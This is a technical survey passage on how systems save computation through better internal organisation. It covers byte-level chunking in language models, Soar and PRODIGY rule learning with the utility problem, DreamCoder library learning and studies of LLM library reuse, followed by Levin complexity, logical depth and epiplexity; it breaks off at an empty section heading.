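The differences in bits per byte should be read with caution. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that this measure can favour one tokenizer over another before any learning has happened. An untrained model that gives all 256 bytes equal probability needs 8 bits per byte. One that gives 65,536 tokens equal probability needs 16 bits per token, which is only 4 bits per byte if its tokens average four bytes. Among models trained on the same documents with 85 different tokenizers, the correlation between bits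 per byte and test scores was never stronger than −0.30, far weaker than the −0.93 among the 31 models that Huang and colleagues compared. H-Net's test scores are therefore better evidence for it than its lower bits per byte.

### Chunking in larger models

The largest H-Net in these comparisons had 1.6 billion weights. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) converted an existing token-based model into a byte-level one with about 7 billion weights, using less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. The new model was competitive with the original on standard tests and much better at questions about spelling. But the conversion starts by reproducing the token-based model's behaviour, so the result doesn't show that a network of that size can find good units from scratch.

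Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, tested how long chunks should be by training 988 Byte Latent Transformers, with up to about 7 billion weights, at average chunk lengths from 1 to 12 bytes. For a fixed amount of training computation, the best average length on English text was about 3.7 bytes. It fell to about 3.3 bytes with 20 times as much computation.

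Longer chunks let a larger model run on the same resources, but in one comparison the larger model scored lower. A model with 3.3 billion weights and four-byte chunks scored 70.6% on a common-sense test, while one with 6.7 billion weights and eight-byte chunks scored 68.6%. Both needed about the same resources per byte. Limisiewicz and colleagues suspect that shorter chunks help because the model then does more computation on the same text.

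The best chunk length also depends on how much information each byte carries. When the researchers padded English text with meaningless bytes to double its length, the best chunk length grew from 3.7 to 7.0 bytes. For Hindi, whose script takes several bytes per character, it was 8.1. A tokenizer or target length that works well for English may therefore work poorly for other languages.

The systems differ in how much they leave to learning:

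| System | What it learns | What its designers set |
|---|---|---|
| History compressor | Which inputs it can predict, and so which ones go up | The rule that failures go up, and how near a miss counts as correct |
| Byte-pair encoding | Which bytes to merge, from counts made before the network trains | The merging rule and the vocabulary size |
| Byte Latent Transformer | How uncertain each next byte is | The boundary rule and the level of uncertainty that triggers it |
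| H-Net | Where the boundaries go, together with everything else | The number of levels, the target length and the form of the boundary score |

A network may not need any of these mechanisms to form chunks. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers with up to 3 billion weights on bytes, with no built-in boundaries. When a 1-billion-weight model copied a string of words with the spaces removed, its middle layers repeatedly drew on a few positions near the ends of words. The researchers averaged the signals within short spans of text, so that 7 of the model's 28 layers worked on a sequence about a quarter as long. The model did almost as well as before without retraining, while the same change badly damaged a token-based model.

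The byte models had evidently learned to gather information into local units, but this didn't reduce the computation needed to run them, because their layers still processed every byte until the researchers themselves shortened the sequence. The byte models predicted text better than token-based models with the same number of weights, but always worse than token-based models trained with the same amount of computation.

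## Turning solved problems into reusable procedures

Besides grouping inputs into chunks to shorten what it has to read, a system can turn a problem it has solved into a procedure that shortens its work on similar problems. This is the most literal kind of self-optimisation, because the system runs rules or programs that it wrote itself. Researchers can directly test whether a shorter procedure saves work by timing the system before and after it learns.

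### Storing the result of a search

Soar is a problem-solving program whose long-term memory consists of if-then rules. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes how it learns. Soar solves a problem one move at a time. If its rules don't settle which move to make, it reaches an *impasse* and sets itself a subgoal, such as finding out which of three moves is best. It may have to search for the answer. Once it resolves the impasse, it stores a new rule so that it won't have to search next time.

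The new rule should mention only the facts that mattered. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, give a simplified example. Soar knows six facts, A to F, before the subgoal begins. One rule uses A and B to derive G. Two others use C, D, E and F to derive H and I, and a fourth uses H and I to derive the result, J. Soar then builds the new rule as follows:

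1. It starts from the result, J, and finds the rule that produced it.
2. It traces that rule's inputs, H and I, back to the facts that existed before the subgoal, which are C, D, E and F.
3. It stores "if C, D, E and F, then J", and replaces the names of particular objects with variables so that the rule can apply to other objects.

G played no part in the result, so A and B don't appear. The version Laird and colleagues tested was cruder and kept nearly every earlier fact that Soar had looked at, including those it examined on the way to a dead end.

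When the same conditions come up again, the rule supplies J without an impasse or a search. Soar can use a new rule after learning it once. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) notes that ACT-R, a similar system, has to learn a rule several times before using it, and that researchers had to make Soar more like ACT-R in this respect to model human learning closely.

Laird and colleagues tested chunking on the Eight Puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one gap. Suppose the gap is at the left of the middle row and should be in the centre. Three tiles could move into it, and Soar has no rule for choosing between them. It tries sliding tile 8 to the left, which puts the gap in the centre. It then stores a rule that, roughly, a move succeeds if it puts the gap where it belongs and every other tile is either in place or doesn't matter yet.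 The rule doesn't mention tile 8 because Soar didn't use its number to evaluate the move.

This makes the rules surprisingly general. Richard Korf had shown that a table of 35 move sequences is enough to solve every solvable arrangement for a given goal. If Soar learned each sequence separately, it would need 170 rules. Sequences that end in the same moves can share rules, which reduces the number to 112. Rules that also work when the board is rotated or reflected reduce it to 83, and rules that carry over from one tile to another reduce it to 61. Laird and colleagues ran only the 61-rule case and worked out the others by hand.

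Soar learned all 61 rules from three carefully chosen problems, but it was too slow to find the longer sequences by itself, so a person told it which moves to try first. The rules' generality also depended on how the researchers had represented the board. Korf's program stored a list of positions, one per tile, so it couldn't look up a position without knowing which tile was there. Rules learned from that list would have included the tile numbers and failed to transfer, and Soar couldn't invent a better representation itself.

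Chunking shortens Soar's solutions, but it doesn't compress Soar's knowledge. Each new rule is meant to save work, but it follows from rules that Soar already had. Soar never deletes the old rules, so its memory only grows.

### When learning makes a system slower

A stored rule saves time when it applies, but the system has to keep checking whether it applies. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) point out in *Acquiring effective search control rules* that using such rules must save more time in total than the system spends testing whether they are relevant. Otherwise, learning makes the system slower, which is known as the *utility problem*.

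For a single rule, the net benefit is

(times it applies × time saved) − (times the system checks it × time per check).

In this invented example, a system makes 1,000 decisions and checks every rule at each one. Each rule saves 100 milliseconds of search whenever it applies.

| Rule | Time per check | Times it applies | Search time saved | Time spent checking | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
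| Common situation, quick check | 1 ms | 20 | 2,000 ms | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms saved |
| Rare situation, quick check | 1 ms | 5 | 500 ms | 1,000 ms | 500 ms lost |
| Common situation, slow check | 30 ms | 20 | 2,000 ms | 30,000 ms | 28,000 ms lost |

All three rules are correct and shorten the solution whenever they apply, but only the first is worth keeping. A system that stores everything it learns can therefore get slower with experience, either by accumulating thousands of rules like the second or by acquiring a few like the third.

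Steven Minton's 1988 book describes PRODIGY, a problem solver that estimated the benefit of each of its rules as it worked and discarded those that took more time than they saved. Zito-Wolf (1991) reports in *Book Review* that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of its rules. It then solved problems two to three times faster in three simple domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. Rules written by hand did only slightly better.

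That is a real gain, but smaller than one might hope. A rule that eliminates bad options at every step should save exponentially more time as problems get longer, but Zito-Wolf notes that Minton's measurements didn't clearly show this. Most of the useful rules also came from choices that had failed or undone earlier progress, so storing successful solutions may not be the best way to learn from them.

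Tambe and colleagues studied rules that are slow to check. They compared Soar's performance before and after chunking on eight tasks. In the last column, 1 means no change and higher numbers mean Soar got faster.

| Task | Rules learned | Reduction in steps | Increase in time per step | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times | 25 times | 0.25 |
| Two queens | 3 | 5.2 times | 17 times | 0.32 |
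| Grid | 14 | 13.5 times | 17 times | 0.85 |
| Eight Puzzle | 11 | 6.5 times | 6.7 times | 0.99 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.1 times | 2.2 times | 5.0 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 times | 1.2 times | 5.2 |
| Water jug | 11 | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.2 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.3 |

Chunking cut the number of steps in every task, but three tasks took longer overall and a fourth took about the same time. Magic square became four times slower after Soar had learned only five rules, so the number of rules can't have caused the slowdown.

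The problem was that Soar checks a rule by finding every combination that fits its conditions, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of conditions. An example is the rule "if you are at x, x connects to z, and z connects to y, then there is a path from x to y". If every point connects to three others, this rule has 9 combinations, and a similar rule for a path with ten links has 59,049.

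In these tasks, chunking had mostly moved the search into rule matching. Soar can use its knowledge to guide a search for a solution, but its rule-checker always looks for every match and can't use that knowledge to skip unpromising ones. A single step can therefore take more work than all the steps it replaced.

Tambe and colleagues tried checking the conditions in a better order, which made the slow tasks two to three times faster per step but didn't solve the problem. Finding the best order could also take up to an hour per rule. Instead, they restricted Soar's rule language so that the time to check a rule grows only in proportion to its length. This makes some tasks less convenient for programmers to describe. The restriction also doesn't guarantee that a new rule will be useful.

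The table makes the problem look more common than it was. The four tasks with rules that took a lot of computation to use were the only ones Tambe and colleagues could find among several dozen that researchers had tried in Soar. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*, a later paper on the problem, nevertheless says that the overhead of using learned knowledge often outweighs its benefits.

### Adding a procedure only when it shortens the whole

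*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that solves problems by writing small programs. The system evaluates a new procedure by whether it shortens the total description of everything solved so far, whereas PRODIGY evaluated a new rule by the time it saved. DreamCoder starts with a library of basic functions and a set of tasks, typically 100 to 200. A task might consist of a few lists of numbers, each paired with its sorted version, and DreamCoder has to write a program that turns each list into the sorted one.

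DreamCoder repeats a cycle of three phases, the last two of which its designers compare to sleep:

1. *Wake.* It searches for programs that solve the tasks, starting with those that a neural network considers most likely.
2. *Abstraction.* It rewrites the programs it has found, looks for parts they share, and adds the most useful ones to the library as new functions.
3. *Dreaming.* It makes up new problems by running random programs from the library, solves them, and trains the network on these solutions and on the real ones. The network learns to predict which functions a task will need.

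In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder tries to minimise

length of the library + total length of the rewritten programs.

This is the minimum description length formula, with the library as the model and the programs as the data.

Ellis and colleagues show how DreamCoder discovers *map*, a standard programming function that does the same thing to every item in a list. It starts with two solutions, here translated into English:

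- *Double every number.* If the list is empty, return an empty list. Otherwise, add the first number to itself, then do the same to the rest of the list.
- *Subtract one from every number.* If the list is empty, return an empty list. Otherwise, subtract one from the first number, then do the same to the rest of the list.

The programs are identical except for the operation on the first number. DreamCoder replaces that operation with a blank, f, which leaves a general procedure called map: "If the list is empty, return an empty list. Otherwise, apply f to the first number, then do the same to the rest." The first program becomes "map, with f = add the number to itself", and the second becomes "map, with f = subtract one".

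Suppose each original program takes 60 bits, the definition of map takes 65, and each rewritten program takes 20. With one program, adding map would increase the total from 60 bits to 85. With two, it reduces the total from 120 to 105, and with ten, from 600 to 265. A function therefore enters the library only if enough programs use it.

The shared part is rarely this obvious in real code, because two programs can do similar things in different ways. DreamCoder has to rewrite them until the similarity appears. Even with a limit on how far each version can depart from the original, there are about 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite the programs in this example, and listing them would take centuries. DreamCoder can represent all of them in minutes because it stores only one copy of each part that many versions share.

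### How a library shortens the search

The number of programs DreamCoder may have to try is roughly the number of options at each step raised to the power of the program's length. A new function makes programs shorter but adds an option to every step. This is a version of the utility problem, because each function in the library enlarges the search even when a task doesn't need it.

Shortening the program usually affects the size of the search much more than enlarging the library does. A task that needs 32 function calls, with 20 options for each, has about 4 × 10⁴¹ possible programs. If the library doubles to 40 functions and the program shrinks to five calls, there are only about 100 million. If the network can then narrow the options to ten per call, 100,000 remain.

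The lengths in this example come from DreamCoder, which learned to filter a list, used that to find the largest number, and used that in turn to find the nth largest. It then sorted a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. This program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. Written with only the original functions, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

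Here, a better internal code enormously reduces the computation needed to find the program. Running the program still takes about as much computation as before, because each of the five calls runs all the basic operations it stands for.

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains. Besides processing lists, it edited text, drew pictures, built towers of blocks, described patterns such as phone numbers, fitted curves, wrote basic recursive programs and found equations for physical laws.

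Given ten minutes per problem, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a programming competition before learning and 79.6% afterwards. Its average search time fell from 235 seconds to 40. Under the competition's more generous limits, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best entrant's 82.4%. DreamCoder used one library it had learned itself instead of the hand-made set of functions that the competition supplied for each problem.

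In physics, it learned 93% of 60 laws and identities from numerical examples. It started with arithmetic and functions for handling lists, built the basics of vector algebra from them, and then found a general form of the inverse square law that it used for both gravity and electric force.

The text-editing results don't isolate the effect of the library, because DreamCoder's network was improving at the same time. Ellis and colleagues therefore also tested versions without library learning and versions without the network. The full system solved the most new problems in every domain where they compared them. The difference was largest for drawing and tower building, where the full system solved nearly all the problems and no other version solved more than 60%.

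A version that added whole solutions to its library, without looking for shared parts, solved fewer problems than the full system. This is better evidence that compression helps than the comparison with no library, because both versions could reuse past work but only the full system had broken it into parts that suited new problems.

DreamCoder still relied heavily on its designers, who chose the initial functions and collected tasks that had a lot in common. For lists and text, the initial functions already included map. When DreamCoder began with only a few very basic operations, it rediscovered map and other standard functions, but needed about five days on 64 processors to solve 20 introductory programming exercises.

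### Do language models reuse what they store?

Many recent systems ask a language model to write helper functions or lemmas (small results that help prove larger ones), store them and retrieve them for later problems. The model already knows several programming languages, so it might seem better equipped than DreamCoder to build a library. The systems' developers often report higher scores and attribute them to the growing library.

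*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) checked whether two of these systems used their libraries. LEGO-Prover writes mathematical proofs for a computer to check and stores lemmas. TroVE answers mathematical questions by writing Python programs and stores functions.

LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them were given to the model in its final, successful attempts at a problem. Only one lemma appeared word for word in more than one solution, and that one appeared in two. Searching for the lemmas' names instead of their full text found only a few more.

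TroVE's libraries contained just 15 functions after 3,201 questions. Correct solutions reused two of them a total of three times. One checks for perfect squares and the other for prime numbers.

The researchers then prevented reuse altogether. In a small test of 12 problems, LEGO-Prover solved one fewer when it could not share anything between problems. TroVE did better without its library on three of four types of question. On number theory, for instance, its accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%.

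The systems' higher scores probably came from features other than their libraries. TroVE writes 15 programs for each question and chooses the most common answer, which helps with or without a library. LEGO-Prover gets extra attempts to correct failed lemmas.

A model might also benefit from a stored lemma by adapting it rather than copying it. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tested this by measuring how much of each lemma's text reappeared in a proof. LEGO-Prover did adapt the lemmas it retrieved, but almost always for a single problem. Retrieved lemmas were no more likely to resemble parts of two different proofs than lemmas it had never retrieved.

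They also found that each proof attempt with LEGO-Prover costs about six times as much as with a simpler method that has no library, because LEGO-Prover uses extra computation to improve its library. With o3-mini, a reasoning model, it costs 14 times as much. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The three models worked on different numbers of problems, so the rows aren't comparable.

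| Model | No library | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

The library appears to help the two stronger models when LEGO-Prover and the simpler method get the same number of attempts, but when they get the same amount of computation, the advantage disappears for GPT-4o and the simpler method does better with o3-mini. Because the library might need time to become useful, the researchers also gave the simpler method enough attempts to use as much computation as LEGO-Prover's full runs. The simpler method still did about as well or better.

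*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) reached much the same conclusion about TroVE. Most of TroVE's advantage disappeared when a simple method without a library also got 15 attempts per question. Preliminary tests on three sets of questions about tables gave similar results.

These results count against the two systems, but language models may still be able to build useful libraries. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the mathematical questions were too varied to reward reuse, and that Python's standard libraries already covered most of what the questions had in common. DreamCoder had more to gain from a library because it started with few functions and worked on closely related tasks. The models in these tests are also much weaker than current ones. An agent that works on one large program for weeks probably meets the same subproblem far more often than a system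 answering unrelated exam questions.

A lemma that helps with only one problem would rarely be worth storing by the standards of DreamCoder and PRODIGY. A collection of 20,000 such lemmas is more a record of past work than a library for future use. To show that an agent benefits from its saved skills or notes, a study should therefore report how often the agent reuses them and compare it with an agent that has the same budget but no saved skills or notes.

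### Answering without the reasoning

A language model can also store a solved problem in its weights. It works out answers by reasoning at length, then trains on the questions and final answers with the reasoning removed. If this works, the model can answer similar questions immediately, much as a new rule lets Soar skip a search. The new knowledge doesn't add a separate check for whether it applies, as a Soar rule does, because the model does the same amount of arithmetic per token whatever it has learned.

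Yu and colleagues tried this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). They used questions without supplied answers and kept the model's own answers where they were consistent. The model learned to skip several kinds of intermediate step, such as rephrasing a question before answering it, removing misleading material from a prompt, and breaking the evaluation of a text into parts. On school mathematics problems, however, its direct answers remained much worse than those it reached through step-by-step reasoning.

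A likely reason is that rephrasing a question or ignoring a misleading remark is nearly the same operation each time, so a model can learn it as a habit. But each mathematics problem has its own intermediate results, and later steps depend on them. A model that has to answer immediately can't write those results down, so it must compute them all within the fixed number of layers available for the next token.

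## Why a short description can be slow to use

Some answers take many steps to compute even when the instructions are short. The few-line program for the digits of π is an example, because the usual methods calculate all the earlier digits to reach a distant one. This is a problem for the claim that a better internal code saves computation.

The record calculation of pi reached 314 trillion digits. According to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), it ran for nearly 110 days on a single server. The finished digits fill 300,000 gigabytes, dev.ua reports, and the run needed seven times as much storage. A short program can produce these digits, but someone who has only the program has to wait months for the last one. Someone who has the stored digits can look it up in a fraction of a second, though only because somebody already ran the program.

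A better rule can sometimes be both short and fast. The Bailey-Borwein-Plouffe (BBP) formula gives distant base-16 digits of π without computing the earlier ones. People use it to check a few digits at the end of a record calculation, and *Records Set by y-cruncher* describes this check as very fast compared with the main computation. For a 2021 record of 62.8 trillion digits, *Pi* lists 108 days of computation and 34.4 hours of verification. But nobody knows an equally fast shortcut for decimal digits, and a program's length doesn't indicate whether a faster program exists.

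### Putting a price on time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes it. For each program that prints a given string, Levin's complexity adds

length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it takes),

and the string's complexity is the lowest total.

Suppose the task is to print 1,000 decimal digits of π, starting at the trillionth. The rule calculates π from the beginning. The table holds every digit up to the last one needed. The cached result holds only the 1,000 digits, saved from an earlier run. The lengths and step counts below are invented but roughly plausible.

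| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Length + log₂ of steps | Length + steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 2,000 | 10¹⁶ | 2,053 | about 10¹⁶ |
| Table | 3.3 trillion | 10,000 | 3.3 trillion | 3.3 trillion |
| Cached result | 3,400 | 10,000 | 3,413 | 13,400 |

The rule scores better than the cached result on Levin's measure, even though it takes a trillion times as many steps. Doubling the running time adds only one bit to the score, so the rule would still score better if it ran 2¹³⁰⁰ times longer, which no computer could do.

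Taking the logarithm of running time makes sense when someone still has to search for the program. One more bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, and running every candidate for twice as long doubles the time spent on each, so either change doubles the work of the search. Levin's measure therefore suits a system like DreamCoder, whose learned library made programs much quicker to find but not much quicker to run. For someone who already has the program, the last column matters more, and the cached result does far better there.

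The best choice also depends on how many questions people ask. If a thousand people each want a different stretch of digits, the cached result can help at most one of them. Answering them all takes 10¹⁹ steps with the rule and 10 million with the table, plus the 10¹⁶ steps it took to fill the table. As with the rules that Soar stored, saving an answer is worthwhile only if the system uses it often enough.

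### Logical depth

Levin's measure combines length and time in one number. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, kept them separate by asking how long it takes to produce an object from a nearly shortest description. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he calls this time *logical depth* and describes it as the plausible number of computational steps in the object's history.

His later essay, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), gives a precise definition. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. In the π example, the cached result is about 1,400 bits longer than the rule, so it could be compressed by about that much. If every program that produces the 1,000 digits in fewer than 10¹⁶ steps could be compressed by at least that much, the digits would be 10¹⁶-deep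 with about 1,400 bits of significance.

Bennett suggests that the second million digits of π may be deep, because the only known short program for them is slow. Nobody has proved this, and there might be an undiscovered short program that runs fast. No algorithm can compute depth in general, for much the same reason that none can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

A deep object has a short description, but computing the object from that description takes a lot of work. A million zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them quickly, and so are a million coin tosses, because their shortest description is a literal copy that a computer can print immediately. Bennett proved that a fast process has only a low probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one. A fast process can copy a deep object, though, which is why a stored result is useful.

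The most extreme case is Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. The first 20 binary digits of omega are enough to determine whether each program of up to 20 bits ever stops. There may be as many as a million such programs, so 20 bits can replace a table of a million answers.

To use those 20 bits, someone would have to run all possible programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that stop. Once the total matches the 20 bits, any program of up to 20 bits that is still running will run forever, because stopping would push the total too high. But as the code gets longer, the wait grows faster than any computable function, so the code is useless in practice even though it contains enough information to determine which programs stop. Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, calls having information without the computing power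 to use it "the irony of inscrutability".

### Structure within a time limit

Logical depth measures how long a short description takes to run, but a learner with a limited budget needs to know which description to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* answers this by applying the minimum description length principle only to programs that run within a time limit. Among those, it chooses the program that minimises

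length of the program + expected number of bits to encode the data with its probabilities.

The first part is the *epiplexity*, the structure that a learner with that much time can use. The second is the *time-bounded entropy*, everything that looks random to that learner, whether or not it is.

In this invented example, a simple but slow rule produces a million bits of data, and a learner can choose between three programs.

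| Program | Time needed | Program length in bits | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats each bit as a coin toss | 1 second | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Uses a catalogue of common patterns | 1 hour | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 |
| Runs the exact rule | 1,000 years | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

A learner with one minute has to treat the data as random. With a day, it should use the catalogue, and with unlimited time, it should use the exact rule. The data's apparent randomness falls with each increase in time, but the learner's model grows from 100 bits to 50,000 and then shrinks to 1,000.

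The best code for a learner depends on how much computing power it has, and a learner with little may need a longer model than one with a lot. A learner with only a day to compute would gain nothing from switching to the shortest description if that description takes more than a day to run.

### When a simple sequence looks random

A *pseudorandom generator* turns a short random seed into a much longer sequence. Suppose it turns 256 bits into a million. An observer with unlimited time could try the 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds one by one until one reproduced the sequence. The seed and the generator would then describe the sequence in perhaps a few thousand bits.

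A limited learner can't try that many seeds. By definition, the output of a secure generator passes every test of randomness that runs in a reasonable time (technically, polynomial time). Predicting the next bit noticeably better than chance would be such a test, so a limited learner can't do that either. It needs about one bit to encode each bit of the sequence, as it would for coin tosses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that, for such a learner, the sequence has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, as most cryptographers believe.

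Anyone who knows the seed can run the short program and regenerate the sequence in a moment, but finding the seed takes a long time. Bennett calls an object *cryptic* if it is hard to work out a nearly shortest program from the object itself.

Looking for the shortest program that also runs quickly isn't enough, because that program could have the right seed built in, and the sequence would then count as simple. Epiplexity averages over all the seeds the generator might have received, so the learner can't have the right one built in.

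### Three rules of eight bits

A simple computation can also produce structure that a limited learner can find. An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At each step, every cell gets a new value that depends only on its old value and its two neighbours' old values. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, one for each combination. The rule's name is those eight bits written as a decimal number.

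The epiplexity paper trained transformers to look at a row of 64 cells and predict its state 48 steps later. It estimated the two quantities for 100 million tokens of such answers.

| Rule | New value after 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001, 000 | Loss during training | Apparent randomness | Learned structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
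| 30 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Barely changed | High | Low |
| 54 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | Kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value. The pattern therefore moves one cell to the right at each step, with 0s and 1s swapped. After 48 steps the swaps cancel out, so the network only has to copy the starting row, shifted 48 cells to the right. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, which the networks could partly predict.

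All three rules are equally long and ran for the same number of steps. Neither the length of a rule nor its running time determines how much structure a learner will find in the output.

However, the results describe these networks better than they describe the rules. The definition covers every program within the time limit, including a loop that applies rule 30 forty-eight times. For 100 million cells, the loop needs about 5 billion updates, while training a network with only 3,000 weights on 100 million tokens takes nearly 2 trillion operations. So the loop fits easily within the time limit, and by the strict definition rule 30's answers should have almost no randomness or structure. The answers appeared random when transformers with at most nine layers had to predict the final row directly, but a laptop could compute them by running the loop. The same objection applies to rule 54.

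### The same games in a different order

In Shannon's theory, the order of a message's parts doesn't change how much information it contains, but the order can matter a lot to a learner with limited computing power. If a file lists two large prime numbers and then their product, predicting the product takes one multiplication. If the product comes first, predicting the primes means factoring it, which could take impractically long.

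The epiplexity researchers tested this with chess games from the website Lichess. Some models were given each game as a list of moves followed by the final board, and others were given the final board first. The moves determine the final board, so in the first order a model can work out the board by following them. In the second, it has to work out which moves could have led to that board.

The models had between 1 million and 160 million weights. Putting the board first raised the loss and the estimated epiplexity, so the models predicted the data less well but learned more structure from it. With little computation, the difference disappeared, presumably because the models had learned only surface patterns common to both orders. This is another reason not to treat low loss as a direct measure of how much a model has learned.

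To test whether the extra structure was useful, the researchers further trained two models with 10 million weights on new tasks, using 50,000 examples each. The two did equally well on chess puzzles, but the board-first model was much better at judging which side was winning.

The researchers think this model had learned a richer representation of the board. That is plausible, but the layout of the tasks could also explain the result. In the judging task, the board came before the answer, as it had in the board-first model's earlier training. The model had no advantage on the puzzles, which used lists of moves. A fairer test would use a task whose layout was new to both models.

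### Concepts that aren't in the rule

A limited learner may do best with concepts that are not part of the rule behind the data. Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The rule includes no concept of an object, yet some patterns stay still, others blink, and a five-cell pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

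Suppose a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells is empty except for a glider. Someone who knows only the rule can predict the board 400 steps ahead by making 400 million cell updates, while someone who recognises the glider can just move it 100 cells. The second method needs a longer model, with a list of objects, their speeds and the results of their collisions, but each prediction takes far less computation. The prediction can be wrong if the glider hits something the list doesn't cover.

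The researchers haven't proved that the Game of Life fits their formal definition of this effect, but they looked for it in experiments with rule 54. Some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly. Others predicted 16 rows in turn, each four steps after the last. Up to a certain compute budget, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and the estimated epiplexity mostly grew with the budget. Beyond that budget, the staged networks suddenly gave the shorter description, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply.

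This is the same rise and fall as in the invented example. The direct networks probably learned a growing collection of travelling patterns, while the others eventually learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly. This explanation was inferred from the description lengths and the loss, and finding the patterns inside the networks would make it more convincing.

Writing out the intermediate rows let a network use a short rule that it couldn't apply 64 times in a single step. A language model that writes out its reasoning benefits in a similar way. However, networks with two, four or eight stages did no better than the direct ones. The researchers suggest that producing a few intermediate rows added more work than it saved, because each prediction was still difficult.

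They also think that drops like this are rare outside such simple worlds. A learner with more computation would normally find more structure in text or photographs. A simulation of the underlying physics might be a much shorter description of the data, but no real computer could run it.

In chess, a more familiar case, a short program could in principle play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, instead learned from games against itself and uses a network with tens of millions of weights. Even allowing for redundant weights, the network surely contains far more information than the rules, which take only a few hundred bytes to write down. This longer description lets AlphaZero judge a position without following every line of play to the end.

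A learner may also need a method that the process behind the data never used. A mystery writer, for example, can choose the murderer at the start, but the reader has to work out who it was from the clues. In another experiment, a program generated sequences of 512 symbols using a table of the probabilities of each of eight symbols following another. The networks saw the sequence and only part of the table. They first learned to use the part they could see, then learned to estimate the rest by counting which symbols followed which, something the generating program never did.

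### How much the estimates can support

Nobody can search every program within a time limit, so the researchers searched only neural networks and estimated their description lengths with the prequential and requential codes. The two methods usually ranked datasets in a similar order, but the prequential estimate was typically several times larger. The missing loop for rule 30 shows that the choice of architecture and training settings can matter a lot, although the researchers expect it to have little effect on the main comparisons.

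If one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data provably grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits, that logarithm is only about 20. The evidence that ordinary data contain much more structure comes from experiments and extrapolation rather than proof.

In those experiments, structure was only a small part of the total information. Text had more structure than chess games, which had more than small photographs, where over 99% of the information looked random. The researchers also derived a formula for how much structure networks could extract with unlimited computation. With their figures for Chinchilla, a trillion tokens of text would contain about 11 gigabytes of structure and 330 gigabytes of apparent randomness. These numbers are rough because they extend a fitted curve far beyond the models it was based on and use the cruder of the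 two codes.

High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful, as the researchers emphasise. A model might learn a lot about how people format their files without getting much better at chess. In one comparison of ways to select training text, the method that gave higher estimated epiplexity also gave better results on other tasks, but one comparison can't show that this usually happens.

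Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, studied an easily computed approximation to epiplexity that a network can maximise during training. They proved that two representations can get the same score even when a simple classifier works perfectly on one and no better than chance on the other. The score reflects how widely a representation spreads its information, but not whether it has kept the features a task needs.

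They then trained image networks on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, without using the labels. One network was trained to maximise the approximate score, calculated from partly masked images, and another to maximise how well a fixed observer could predict its representation. On new images, the observer's prediction error fell by 84% for the second network and only 19% for the first. But the first network's representation led to the right label 7.0% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the second. Both accuracies are very low because the training was short, and each is an average of only two runs. Still, they suggest that the representation that is easiest to predict may not be the most useful.

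## How far better organisation can replace computing power

A better method can save an enormous amount of computation. The BBP formula computes distant digits of π without calculating the earlier ones, and DreamCoder's library allowed an otherwise infeasible search to finish in less than ten minutes. For a system to gain capability by reorganising itself instead of adding hardware, savings like these have to be fairly common, and the system has to find them itself without using more computation on the search than it saves.

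### Raw power and better design

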